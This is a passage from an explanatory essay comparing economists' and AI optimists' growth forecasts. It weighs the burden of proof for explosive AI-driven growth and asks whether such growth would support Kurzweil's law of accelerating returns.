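The forecasts differ mainly on how long human work will remain essential. Amodei's range makes sense if AI can soon replace people in nearly every task, including building more machines, and Acemoglu's figure if AI makes a limited set of existing tasks cheaper. Frey thinks people will still be needed to check the results, and Moll and Imas expect spending to shift towards whatever machines cannot yet supply.

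*From AI boom to economic bust* (The Korea Times, 2026) gives a simple version of the economists' case. It predicts that AI will do little for childcare, construction or hospitality, and calculates that doubling productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up about a fifth of the American and British economies, would raise total output by 20 per cent. The arithmetic is reasonable on that premise, but someone who expects capable robots within ten years would not accept that the other industries are exempt.

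This is why the two sides make so little progress with each other. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that a recent model of such "weak links" by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti contains nothing specific to AI and would have been familiar to growth economists ten years ago. The model carefully measures how automation worked in the past, when people always had tasks left to move to. Optimists claim that this will no longer be true, which past data can neither refute nor support. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the disagreement comes from what each side believed before it considered AI.

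The burden of proof falls more heavily on those who expect explosive growth soon. Their forecast requires AI to do the essential tasks, firms and governments to allow it, and vast investment, all within about a decade. Over a century, the burden is more evenly shared, because a task would have to resist automation for a very long time to keep growth down.

### Would it vindicate Kurzweil?

If AI raised growth, whether this supported the law of accelerating returns would depend on how long the increase lasted and whether growth kept accelerating. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask whether generative AI resembles a light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth while people were adopting it, after which output per hour stayed higher but grew no faster than before. A similar gain from AI would neither strengthen nor weaken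 the broad thesis. A lasting rise in growth to 5 per cent a year would fit the version of the thesis in which the growth rate is constant, but only a rate that kept climbing would fit the version in which it rises.

Those outcomes would look alike for years. A growth rate that started at 2 per cent and doubled every decade would reach 4 per cent after ten years, close to Moll and Imas's baseline. The following decade would test whether the doubling continued, since growth should then reach 8 per cent. Even if growth reached Amodei's range, it would do so later than on Kurzweil's original timetable, since the sentence Kurzweil wrote in 2001 implied growth of 14 per cent by about 2021.

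An AI-driven acceleration would support part of Kurzweil's argument, because it would require two developments he expected: computers helping to design their successors and information technology absorbing the rest of the economy. But he presented acceleration as a general property of technological evolution, whereas growth in the leading economies stopped accelerating once extra output no longer produced extra researchers. If machines restored that link, they would show that a new input can restart acceleration. The outcome would still depend on how quickly ideas become harder to find. With φ at −2 and no second feedback loop through production, the growth rate would fall by three-quarters by the time technology had doubled, even if the number of machine researchers grew in proportion to technology.
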